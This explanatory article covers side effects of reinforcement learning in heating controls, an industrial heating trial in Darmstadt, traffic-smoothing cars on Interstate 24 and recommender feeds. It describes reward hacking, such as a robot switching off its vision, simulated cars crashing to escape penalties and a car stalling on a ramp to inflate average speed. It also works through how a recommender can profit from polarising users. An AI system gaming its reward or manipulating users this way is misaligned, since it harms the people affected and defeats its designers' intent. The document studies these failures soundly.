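# Unintended side effects of reinforcement learning in physical control and recommender systems

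## How a reinforcement learning system acts on the world and learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts so that later actions score higher. Researchers have applied it to heating and cooling, traffic, electricity supply and the choice of what people see on social media. In all of these, the program acts on the same system it learns from, so it can cause side effects, which are changes to that system that the score leaves out and nobody wanted.

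An engineer can write down the physical laws that govern how a house responds to its thermostat, but not laws for how a viewer responds to a video app. *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, a Berkeley thesis, covers both kinds of system but uses different methods for each. For physical systems with linear dynamics, it shows that an engineer can estimate the unknown coefficients from data, design a controller that tolerates the estimation error, and guarantee safety with a bounded loss of performance. It drops that framework for systems that make decisions about people, because people are hard to measure and predict and because there is no settled way to turn human values into a mathematical objective.

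### State, action, policy and reward

The state is all the information needed to predict what happens next, given an action. Real systems usually observe only part of it. A thermostat measures the room's temperature but doesn't detect an open window, and an app records that someone skipped a video but not that she was tired. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and the reward is the number it learns to accumulate. The app in the table is a hypothetical example from *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning.

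| | Thermostat | Video app |
|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperatures, weather, time of day, electricity price | What the viewer has watched and skipped |
| Action | Turn the furnace on or off | Play a particular video next |
| Policy | A rule from temperatures to furnace settings | A rule from viewing history to the next video |
| Reward | A negative score for energy use and discomfort | Minutes watched |

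Control engineers have older words for the same things. They call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they minimise costs rather than maximise rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

Of the four parts, the reward does most to determine what the system will ignore. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) gives a typical one for a home with eight heating zones:

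$$r_t = -\omega \lambda_E P_t - (1-\omega)\lambda_T \sum_{i=1}^{8} c(T_{i,t})$$

Here $P_t$ is the power that the equipment draws and $T_{i,t}$ is the temperature of zone $i$. The discomfort $c$ is zero between 20 and 26 °C and rises by one for each degree outside that band. The weight $\omega$ sets how much comfort the system gives up to save energy, and the two constants $\lambda$ put power and temperature on a common scale. Humidity and air movement also affect comfort, but the formula omits them because the testbed had no sensors for them.

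An omission like that affects the agent's behaviour because the agent "maximises the reward exactly as written", according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field. The reward for one controller in the review depends only on the squared difference between the room temperature and 22 °C, so stale air does not lower it. The controller's designers added separate logic that overrides any action that would push indoor carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million.

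### How far ahead the system looks

A reinforcement learning system maximises the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward counts. For other values, Murphy's rule of thumb is that $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ corresponds to a horizon of about $T$ steps.

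Suppose the thermostat acts every 15 minutes. Preheating the house lowers the reward by 1 unit now and prevents 3 units of discomfort two hours (eight steps) later. With $\gamma = 0.75$, a horizon of about an hour, the benefit is worth $3 \times 0.75^8 \approx 0.3$ now, so the policy with the highest return leaves the furnace off. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a horizon of about a day, the benefit is worth 2.8, so the policy with the highest return preheats the house.

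A similar calculation applies to the app. Suppose one video keeps the viewer watching for 10 minutes, after which she leaves, and another keeps her for 6 minutes and leads to two more videos of 6 minutes each. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the return of the second choice is $6 + 1.8 + 0.54 = 8.3$, so the app plays the 10-minute video. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the return of the second choice is 16.3, so the app plays the first 6-minute video instead. The two choices have equal returns when $\gamma$ is about 0.46.

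Lengthening an agent's horizon can switch its choice and then switch it back, as an example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. One branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The other gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn, for a return of $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The delayed branch has the higher return only when $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the gain of 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate 10, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain.

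Designers choose the discount factor $\gamma$, often without precedent to guide them. Gilbert and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes hard just before each stop sign because its horizon is too short, and another that crawls along to save fuel for distant junctions because its horizon is too long. The choice is more delicate when the system acts on people, because an app with $\gamma$ near 1 can gain reward by changing what a viewer will want tomorrow, which would gain it nothing at $\gamma = 0$.

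### Three loops

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, according to what changes in response to what.

In control feedback, a fixed policy responds to each new observation. A thermostat reads its sensor many times a second and turns the furnace on or off based on the reading. A video app does the same when a viewer swipes past a cooking video and a fixed rule selects a football video next. Cruise control also uses control feedback, but it isn't considered reinforcement learning because engineers set its parameters by hand.

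Behavioural feedback changes the policy, the system's rule for choosing actions. If a room keeps overshooting its target temperature, a smart thermostat might change how quickly it fires the furnace. A video app tries out videos, measures how long people watch, and updates its rule for choosing them. To do this well, the system must sometimes explore by trying an action whose value is uncertain, instead of exploiting the best one known so far. The white paper raises the question of who is responsible for what someone sees if she starts watching violent extremist videos and the app learns to offer more of them.

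The third loop, which the white paper calls exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, runs through the wider world. Video makers notice what the app promotes and turn to outrage and conspiracy to get promoted, which changes the videos the policy can choose from. Thermostats that allow finer control may change what people consider a comfortable home, and they can change a whole town's electrical load.

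Field data on the last of these comes from devices on automated schedules, not from reinforcement learning. Utility Dive reported on a Cornell University study of homes whose owners had donated data from their Ecobee thermostats. The average morning peak in heating demand was 40% higher than earlier estimates because the devices let houses cool overnight and then reheated them all at about the same time. A random delay before each heat pump starts is a simple remedy for small local networks. The study's co-author Max Zhang was more worried about regional grids, where a winter morning peak occurs when there is little solar power and fossil fuel plants fill the gap. He did not think this was a problem yet, since few homes had heat pumps.

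What counts as exogenous feedback depends on what the designers modelled. If they give the thermostat a signal for the load on the grid and reward it for keeping that load down, part of the exogenous feedback becomes ordinary control. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, accept this in principle but doubt that it can go very far, because the system would need observations rich enough, and a horizon long enough, to cover whatever it disturbs.

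### What counts as a side effect

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the modern statement of the side effects problem. It describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If knocking the vase over saves a moment, the robot will probably do it. A designer who foresees this can penalize broken vases, but the room also contains sockets, walls and much else, and it may not be feasible to penalize every possible disruption.

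The vase is at risk because the objective gives it no weight. Even a tiny gain on the task is then enough to justify major damage to anything the reward leaves out. More training does not help, since the fault would remain "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Amodei and colleagues also expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a disturbance is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

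Some unplanned changes are not worth preventing. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on deploying such systems, notes that a delivery robot should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants. The term "side effect" is therefore best kept for changes that the reward does not count and the designers did not want. The Cornell morning peak is a clear case. The thermostats warmed the houses by breakfast, as intended, but burdened the grid, which no household's settings accounted for.

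Reward hacking also produces a high reward, but it defeats the reward's purpose. A cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess could switch off its own vision. Unlike the vase-breaking robot, which moved the box, this robot would not have done its task.

Unsafe exploration is a fault in the learning process, and it can happen even when the objective is correct. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that tries different ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The resulting penalty would teach the robot never to do this again, but the damage would already have happened.

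Ordinary malfunctions can occur without any learning. In January 2016, Nest thermostats across the United States stopped working in cold weather. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold* describes a reporter who had set his to 70 °F and woke at four in the morning to find his baby's room at 64 °F. A December software update had drained the batteries. A cold house scores badly on any reward that a thermostat designer would write, so no policy was gaining reward from the failure, and the remedy was to correct the program.

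These categories are harder to tell apart when people are part of the environment. Suppose the app increases the minutes people watch by leaving them anxious and unable to stop. This is reward hacking if the app's owner chose minutes as a stand-in for enjoyment. If the owner wanted only minutes, the app has worked as intended and the anxiety is a side effect.

### Feeds that only resemble reinforcement learning

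In the strict sense, reinforcement learning means finding a policy that maximises reward over many steps when each action affects what comes later. Many social media feeds do not do this, although Google has pushed towards recommenders that do. Gilbert and colleagues list the obstacles: a platform may have millions of videos to choose from, nobody has a good model of how viewers change, and a large model can be retrained once a day at most. Companies have instead relied on supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict a quantity such as the chance of a click. Engineers then write the rule that turns these predictions into a ranking.

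The contextual bandit, common in advertising, is halfway between the two. It observes a context, such as a web page, picks an action, collects a reward and learns from it. Its mathematics assumes that the next context does not depend on its last action, so it explores and updates without planning to change anyone. Gilbert and colleagues count this as some protection against manipulation. However, the model also leaves out whatever the recommendations do to viewers, so the designers have to catch those effects by other means.

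A predictor that learns from its own results can still enter a loop much like behavioural feedback. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) describes how a company typically deploys one model to many users, gathers data on what they do, and trains a replacement hours, days or weeks later. Each model therefore shapes the data used to train the next.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out the arithmetic for a platform that predicts watch time and gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. Let $f^*$ be the watch time that a video earns on its merits and $f_t$ the current prediction. If each predicted minute adds $\beta$ minutes of real watching through better placement, then retraining on the results gives

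$$f_{t+1} = f^* + \beta f_t$$

(Hardt's version also puts a coefficient on $f^*$, here set to 1.) If $f^*$ is 4 minutes for a video and $\beta = 0.5$, a first prediction of 4 minutes leads to 6 minutes of watching. The retrained model predicts 6, and watch time rises to 7. The next retraining raises it to 7.5, and it eventually settles at $4/(1-0.5) = 8$. At that point the prediction matches the watch time exactly, but it also causes half of it.

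If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the unmodified loop never settles. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can make it settle, however strong the influence. With $\beta = 1.1$ and a penalty weight of 1, predictions for the same video level off near 4.4 minutes, although people then watch for twice as long as the model predicts.

If $\beta$ is the same for every video, the better video still ranks higher, but if $\beta$ varies between videos, the order can reverse. A video worth 4 minutes with $\beta = 0.2$ settles at 5 minutes, while one worth 3 minutes with $\beta = 0.5$ settles at 6. The platform could not detect this reversal from its accuracy figures, since both predictions come true.

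*Performative Prediction* (2020), which set out the theory behind this work, calls such a resting point performatively stable, meaning that the model has the lowest possible error on the data it brings about. A performatively optimal model is selected with its own influence taken into account in advance, so that its predictions do best once the world has reacted to them. Repeated retraining aims only at stability and never compares the futures that different predictions would cause, whereas a strict reinforcement learner with a long horizon does.

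In practice, a recommender trained only to predict can resemble a reinforcement learning system in two ways. First, a model scored on accuracy does well when people are easy to predict, so, as Gilbert and colleagues point out, its success can mean that people have become more predictable, whether or not that is good for them. Second, engineers choose which models to keep. If they always keep the version with the most watch time, watch time rises from version to version even though each model learned only to predict, a process the white paper calls "human-driven RL". So evidence that a feed changes its users does not by itself show that reinforcement learning caused the change.

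Researchers disagree about how to prevent side effects. Many control engineers would keep the system within fixed limits, regardless of the reward it could gain by crossing them. Others would subtract reward for unnecessary changes to the environment, so that the system loses reward for breaking the vase even if nobody thought to list it. Some of those who study recommenders and assistants want to remove the incentive to influence people by designing objectives that give no extra reward for changing the user. Others would make developers accountable to outsiders for a system's objectives and deployment, including Gilbert and colleagues, who propose publicly documenting what a system optimises.

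## How learned controllers of physical systems go wrong

Controllers for boilers, cooling systems and cars usually learn in a simulator, because trial and error on real equipment is slow and can damage it. Most are also tested only there. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 control studies from their abstracts and found that 18 tested only in simulation, while 5 used physical hardware or a working facility.

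*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2021) lists nine difficulties in using learned controllers outside a simulator. The live system yields little data, and engineers may have only logs recorded under a different controller. Sensors and actuators respond late, and some important quantities have no sensor. The controller may have to read and set dozens of values, sometimes within milliseconds, and it must never cross certain limits. The reward has to combine several aims and may express them badly. Operators also want an explanation of what the controller does. Several of these difficulties occurred together in a factory heating network in Darmstadt.

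### The simulator and the plant

The ETA Research Factory is a test site for industrial energy systems. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial of a learned controller on the site's high-temperature heating network. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler burns gas to make heat alone. The controller can charge or discharge one storage tank, but it cannot directly operate a second tank, the buffer, which sits between the heat producers and the consumers. In principle, a good controller would run the heat and power units when electricity is expensive, store the heat and release it later.

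Every three minutes, the policy set each of the three burners to off or one of two temperatures, and the storage tank to charge, idle or discharge. That gives 81 possible actions. A separate rule blocked any action that would stop a heat and power unit within three hours of its start. Ordinary controllers still ran the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank went outside 45 to 85 °C during production, a rule-based fallback controller took over until the temperature was back in range.

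The policy was trained in a simulator that engineers had built from physical models and calibrated with measurements from the plant. Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Calibration had pushed several parameters to the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests that they were compensating for an error in the model or the measurements.

| | Rules, 90 simulated days | Learned, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | Learned, 3 real days |
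|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply deviation (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time, as a measure of wear (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

Supply deviation is how far the temperature at the top of the buffer tank fell below its target, which was 70 °C during production. In simulation, the learned controller did better than the rules on every measure except wear, but on the plant it did worse on every measure except carbon dioxide.

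Three days is too short to cover the weekly pattern of factory demand, and the two real runs began with different tank temperatures. A run that starts with more heat in the tanks can use heat that isn't counted in its operating cost, so the difference of 0.3 cents could come from the starting conditions. The supply deviation is harder to attribute to these limitations. It was more than three times as large under the learned controller, while under the rules it was 1.1 K, the same as in simulation.

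The fallback controller could not have prevented most of these problems. A buffer tank at 66.5 °C is 3.5 K below its target but more than 20 K above the limit at which the fallback rules take over. The limits kept the plant in a safe range, but the learned controller could still supply heat poorly within that range.

Training can magnify the effect of a modest modelling error by favouring policies whose costs the simulator understates. Suppose that engineers compare many policies that would each cost 8.5 cents on the plant, and that the simulator misjudges each cost by up to half a cent in either direction. The policy that looks best will appear to cost about 8.0 cents but will still cost 8.5 cents once installed. Rules that engineers write from experience are not selected this way. The Darmstadt results fit this explanation, although one short trial cannot confirm it.

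A more detailed simulator does not always help. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, trained cruise controllers to save fuel in traffic. A fuel model that reproduces one car's gear shifts can make an unsteady speed appear to use the least fuel, because the optimiser exploits the points where that car changes gear. Traffic contains many kinds of car, so the team used a smoothed model in which a steady speed uses the least fuel. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) instead varies the simulated vehicle's mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip.

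### Hidden state and late effects

Both in simulation and on the plant, the learned controller kept the Darmstadt storage tank on all the time and often switched it between charging and discharging. It never used the second heat and power unit. The cycling made the network's temperature slower to change, which helped keep it stable, but meant missing the chance to generate electricity when prices were high.

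Lademann and colleagues attribute this to three connected faults. The policy received current energy prices but no forecasts of prices or demand, so it had little basis for saving heat for later. The reward may have given too little weight to long-term savings. The discount factor made those savings count for even less.

The discount factor has a large effect when decisions are frequent. At one decision every three minutes, a saving that arrives twelve hours later is 240 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, that saving counts for $0.99^{240} \approx 0.09$ of its value, so it has little influence on the policy. With 0.998, it counts for 0.62. The engineers used an automatic search to choose the discount factor and judged the results by the undiscounted total.

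The tank's sensors also measured only part of its state. Hot water floats on cold, and the tank has only three temperature sensors. If the middle sensor reads hot and the bottom one cold, the boundary between the layers could be anywhere between them, so the tank might be half full of hot water or nearly full. A policy that receives only those readings has to act the same way in both cases. It will discharge too much in one case or too little in the other, and no amount of training on the same readings will let it distinguish them. A record of earlier readings can help, since it shows how much heat has gone in and out.

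Delay is also a problem in traffic control. Jang and colleagues note that waves of braking move slowly down a line of cars, and that an action may take hundreds of steps to meaningfully affect the reward. By then the car has taken hundreds of other actions, and the learning algorithm has to determine which of them affected the reward.

### Wear and exploration

Frequent starts wear out heat and power units. In the Darmstadt simulation, the learned controller shortened their average run from 15.6 hours to 4.4. At that length, a unit running all day would start about five times instead of once or twice. The total reward still rose from −1839 to −1345, because the savings outweighed the penalties for starting a unit and for stopping it too soon. The average run also stayed above the manufacturer's three-hour minimum.

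Wear is easy to undercount because the damage shows up long after training ends. The policy trained on simulated weeks, while a worn engine may fail after years. Gas and electricity have prices, but engineers have to choose the penalty for an extra start themselves. In the Darmstadt study, they set the weights using the rule-based controller as a reference. As the study describes it, the wear measure concerns the running time of the heat and power units, so it would not capture the storage tank's constant reversals.

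Exploration can do damage during training. If a policy on the Darmstadt schedule learned on the live plant and chose 5% of its actions at random, it would issue 24 random commands a day. The effects of each could last much longer than the three minutes between commands, since a tank takes time to reheat. Training in a simulator avoids this but introduces the mismatch between simulator and plant. Lademann and colleagues think live learning is feasible at the site, but only with methods that explore safely and learn from few trials.

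The early traffic controllers that Jang and colleagues trained show why nobody wanted them to learn on a road. The first reward was

$$r_t = -c_0 E_t - c_1 a_t^2$$

where $E_t$ is the automated car's fuel use, $a_t$ is its acceleration and the constants $c$ set the weights. The simulated cars learned to crash in order to avoid penalties. Every moment of driving cost something and no moment earned anything, so a short drive scored better than a long one. The team added a reward of 1 for each step and a penalty for leaving too small or too large a gap, but the crashes continued.

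### Costs that fall on other people

Reward hacking can also harm other people. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt demonstrated this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) using a simulated highway with an on-ramp. A learned policy drove some of the cars, and a formula for human driving moved the others. The researchers wanted short journeys but trained the policy on a proxy, the average speed of all the cars.

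Suppose that 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one more is waiting to join them. If it merges and every car slows to 28, the average speed is 28. If it stops on the ramp and the others keep their speed, the average over all 21 cars is $20 \times 30 / 21 \approx 28.6$. The proxy, average speed, is therefore higher when the car stays on the ramp, even though its passenger never arrives.

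In the experiment, policies with small neural networks merged the car into traffic, while policies with larger networks scored higher by stopping it on the ramp. Past a certain network size, the behaviour switched abruptly and average journey times worsened sharply. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the actions and the noise in the observations, and found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

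These were small policies in a simulator, and the researchers had chosen faulty rewards on purpose. Jang and colleagues tried to avoid such faults in their traffic-smoothing cars but still produced several. Their first two rewards counted only the automated car's own fuel. Most of the controllers trained on the second made fuel economy worse, and where the automated car saved fuel, traffic as a whole did not. The third reward also counted the fuel used by the 24 simulated human drivers behind the car. It eliminated the crashes and raised fuel economy across the whole group by 20%, but the car now left the largest gap its limits allowed. The fourth reward corrected this with a small penalty on the gap. Jang and colleagues point out that without some such penalty, the car would use the least energy by stopping.

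The drivers behind also lost time. In simulation, one controller designed for congestion raised fuel economy on a clear road from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon by lowering the average speed from 72 to 52 miles per hour. The team therefore used a different controller above 60 miles per hour.

A learned controller can also harm people who never come near the machine. None of the 28 data-centre studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed counted the water that a facility withdraws. Evaporating water is one way to cool a building with less electricity, so a controller rewarded only for saving electricity may use more water in a place that is short of it.

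Ullah and colleagues also argue that cheaper computing will lead people to buy more of it. If the cost of computing falls by a fraction $\delta$ and demand responds with elasticity $\varepsilon$, demand grows by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon\delta$. Suppose a controller cuts energy use by 10% and the total cost of computing by 4%, with an elasticity of 1.5. Demand then rises by 6%. If energy use rises in proportion, the net saving is about 4.6%. A test at fixed demand would show the full 10% saving and no fault in the controller. These numbers are illustrative, and Ullah and colleagues have not yet tested their proposed formula on a facility.

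### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a research group called the CIRCLES Consortium put about 100 specially equipped cars into morning rush-hour traffic near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. In these waves, one driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and cars further back stop for no visible reason. An equipped car leaves a larger gap so that it can brake less hard than the car ahead.

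Only some of the fleet ran learned controllers. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a two-layer system in which a central server suggested speeds and a controller in each car acted on them. The reinforcement learning controllers were in Nissan Rogues, while some Toyotas ran hand-designed controllers. Jang and colleagues write of 100 Nissans, but Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control*, count 100 vehicles of three makes in total.

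The reward for the deployed controller was

$$r_t = 1 - c_1 a_t^2 - c_2 (v_t - v_t^{*})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_t^i - c_4 I_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the car's speed and $v_t^{*}$ is the speed the server suggested. The sum is the fuel use of the car and the simulated drivers behind it, and $I_t$ is 1 when the gap ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The policy learned in simulation and changed on the road only when engineers updated the software. It adjusted the speed and gap settings of the car's own cruise control, but did not control the brakes or the accelerator. The cruise control's safety functions stayed on, and it took over if the new software stopped sending commands.

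To make the policy work on as many cars as possible, the team had removed the distance to the car in front from its inputs. The policy received only a signal for whether there was a car within about 80 metres. The factory cruise control still measured the distance and used it.

There were also ordinary malfunctions that week. Some cars in stationary traffic registered the wrong direction of travel because noise in their satellite position made them seem to move backwards. The server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all.

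Cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on the Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, Jang and colleagues looked at how other vehicles moved at different distances behind the nearest active equipped car. They could not observe the same traffic without the equipped cars, and they judged that traffic differed too much from day to day for one morning to serve as a baseline for another.

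Vehicles close behind an equipped car drove more slowly, varied their speed less, and used less fuel. In one sample of slower traffic from Friday, a measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 metres and 14.4 for those between 300 and 600 metres. Jang and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary and say they suggest that the equipped cars dampened traffic waves.

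There are other possible explanations. The equipped cars were not spread at random over lanes, times and levels of congestion, so vehicles near them may already have been in different traffic. The team also estimated fuel use from each vehicle's type and motion. These estimates give the rate of fuel use at each instant, and a slower vehicle can burn less per second without burning less per mile. The road test therefore did not confirm the 9% gain in fuel economy found in simulation. The simulation also assumed that 4% of vehicles were equipped. On the road, no more than 58 cars were actively smoothing traffic at one time, and Nice and colleagues estimate that such cars averaged 2.0% to 2.7% of traffic on Friday.

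The slower speeds are part of how the method works, since a car opens a gap by holding back. The road test did not measure whether the drivers behind arrived later. If they did, they were delayed for the sake of smoother traffic without having chosen it. Gilbert and colleagues ask when a company's fleet might take control of public roads in this way without explicit permission.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in the same test behind a Toyota whose controller was not learned. Engineers built the controller from formulas for safe braking, a target speed and the likely behaviour of the car ahead. Over the 1.4 kilometres behind the Toyota, the variance in speed was 50% lower than in front of it, although the waves began to return after about 600 metres. The Toyota's sensor sometimes lost the car ahead, which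 could have made the controller greatly overestimate the gap and speed up too far. Hidden state is a hazard for any controller that relies on sensors, whether it is learned or written by engineers.

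## How learned recommenders can change their users

A recommender records clicks and watch time but not the interests behind them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice follows politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. An article on federal politics is more likely to interest Alice, but the recommender can't tell this from its data, which are identical for both students. Their interests are a hidden state, like the layers of hot water in the Darmstadt tank, and anything the recommender shows them may change those interests.

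Researchers have studied four mechanisms by which recommendations can change people or what people see:

| Mechanism | What changes | Does it require a policy that looks ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The viewer's interests, through repeated exposure | No |
| Retraining | The data, and through it the ranking | No |
| Tampering | The viewer's opinions or preferences, because changed viewers yield more reward | Yes |
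| Creator adaptation | The items on offer | No |

### Narrowing through repeated exposure

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, ask what happens to a viewer's interest in an item if a recommender keeps showing it. They represent that interest as a number $\mu_t$, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. In their simplest model, each showing changes it according to

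$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$$

where $k$ is the strength with which present interest feeds on itself and $b$ is a constant push. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$ however often the item appears. If $k$ is positive, interest moves away from that level exponentially. With $b = 0$ and $k = 0.05$, an interest of 1 grows to 11.5 after 50 showings. With $k = -0.05$, it shrinks to 0.08, as it might for someone who has grown tired of a song.

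Jiang and colleagues then allow the steps to be random and prove two results about an item that the recommender shows infinitely often. In weak degeneracy, interest eventually exceeds any bound, in one direction or the other. This happens if each showing has some chance of raising interest when it is above some threshold and some chance of lowering it when it is below. In strong degeneracy, interest moves to an extreme and never comes back. This happens if, in addition, no step exceeds a fixed size and, far enough from the centre, the average step moves interest outwards by at least a fixed amount.

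The paper calls these conditions mild, but that description fits the weak ones better. Even an interest that tends to return to its starting level can satisfy the weak conditions, because a long enough run of random steps will eventually carry it past any bound. The alarming result depends on interests being pushed outward at the extremes. The theorem does not address the empirical question of whether this happens in real people or whether they get bored instead.

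The paper's simulation assumes that many items have this effect. A recommender shows one viewer five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. Her chance of clicking on an item rises with her interest in it, from 27% at −1 to 73% at 1. When she clicks, her interest changes by a step specific to the item, and when she doesn't, it changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. For an item with the largest step, 0.01, about 280 showings raise her interest from 1 to 3 and her chance of clicking from 73% to 95%. Some items have negative steps, so her interest in them drifts back towards zero.

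Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders. An "optimal oracle" had access to every item's step and showed the five items with the largest steps. An ordinary oracle had access only to the viewer's current interests and showed the five items that interested her most. Two bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, learned from her clicks, and the fifth recommender showed random items. Her interests moved fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the ordinary oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. In this model, the optimal oracle also earns the most clicks in the long run.

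Better predictions do not help here, since the recommenders with perfect knowledge did worst. Adding a small amount of noise to the ordinary oracle sped up drift, because the noise brought fast-moving items to the top. Only larger amounts slowed it down.

Adding new items worked best. With a fixed pool, the recommender must show at least one item an unlimited number of times, but if the pool grows in proportion to time, it can cap how often it shows each item. UCB and random choice stopped the drift even when the pool grew more slowly, while Thompson sampling needed proportional growth. The drift continued under both oracles regardless. A video app receives new videos constantly, but an "item" in this theory can also be a whole category, such as cooking or politics, and new categories are much rarer.

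The model also treats each item and each user as independent of the others. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this contradicts collaborative filtering, which infers one person's tastes from those of similar people. Jiang and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation of their work. They also list the fact that interest is not directly observed, so a platform would need a good proxy to detect this drift.

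### Retraining on data the system has shaped

A recommender can distort its own data without changing what viewers want. In Hardt's watch-time example, the predictions altered how long people watched, but their preferences may have stayed the same.

*Performative Prediction* gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles down. Let $\varepsilon$ be the sensitivity of the data to the model: if the model's parameters move by a distance $d$, the distribution of the data moves by at most $\varepsilon d$. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one pile of probability into the other.) Let $m$ measure how sharply the loss function curves, and let $L$ limit how fast its gradient changes as the parameters or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

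$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{L}$$

This is because each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon L/m$. When that factor is below 1, the starting model matters less with each round. For a single predicted watch time and squared error, $m$ and $L$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the number of extra minutes watched per predicted minute, so this is the same limit as in Hardt's unmodified loop.

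If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, an app might predict that a road will be clear and so attract enough drivers to jam it. The next model, trained on that result, predicts a jam, which keeps drivers away. The road is then clear, so the model after that predicts a clear road again.

Repeated retraining can settle on a prediction that doesn't have the lowest error. In an example adapted from the same paper, a viewer clicks on a certain video with probability $0.6 + 0.3(p - 0.5)$, where $p$ is the app's prediction. Retraining settles at $p \approx 0.643$, which equals the actual click rate and gives an average squared error of about 0.230. A prediction of 0.75 has a lower error, 0.225, although the actual click rate is then only 0.675. The error is lower because the higher prediction moves the viewer's click rate further from 50%, which makes her clicks easier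 to predict. Retraining doesn't find this prediction because each round fits the current data without accounting for how the new prediction will change her behavior.

Hardt shows that a platform can sometimes estimate its own influence by comparing the predictions of successive models. In the earlier example, the predictions for a video were 4, 6 and 7 minutes. The second change is half the first, so each predicted minute must add half a minute of watching. Subtracting that effect leaves the 4 minutes that people would watch on the video's merits alone. The method fails if either those 4 minutes or the effect of each predicted minute changes between retrainings. It also measures influence only on watch time, which may not reflect a change in the viewer.

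### When changing the user pays

A recommender that maximises reward over many steps can benefit from changing its users, even if doing so loses clicks at first. Suppose a neutral user clicks on balanced items with probability 0.5 and partisan items with probability 0.4. Each partisan item she is shown has a 0.1 chance of permanently polarising her, after which she clicks on partisan items with probability 0.8. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma$.

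If the recommender always shows balanced items, its expected return is

$$V_B = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

If it always shows partisan items, the first one earns 0.4 on average. The user is then polarised with probability 0.1, which makes the remaining return $0.8/(1-\gamma)$, and otherwise she is still neutral and the recommender is back where it started. The return $V_P$ therefore satisfies

$$V_P = 0.4 + \gamma\left(0.1 \times \frac{0.8}{1-\gamma} + 0.9\,V_P\right)$$

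which gives

$$V_P = \frac{0.4 - 0.32\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-0.9\gamma)}$$

The partisan policy is better when $V_P > V_B$. Multiplying both sides by $(1-\gamma)(1-0.9\gamma)$ gives $0.4 - 0.32\gamma > 0.5 - 0.45\gamma$, or $\gamma > 10/13 \approx 0.77$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the partisan policy has a value of 13.2 and the balanced policy has a value of 10.

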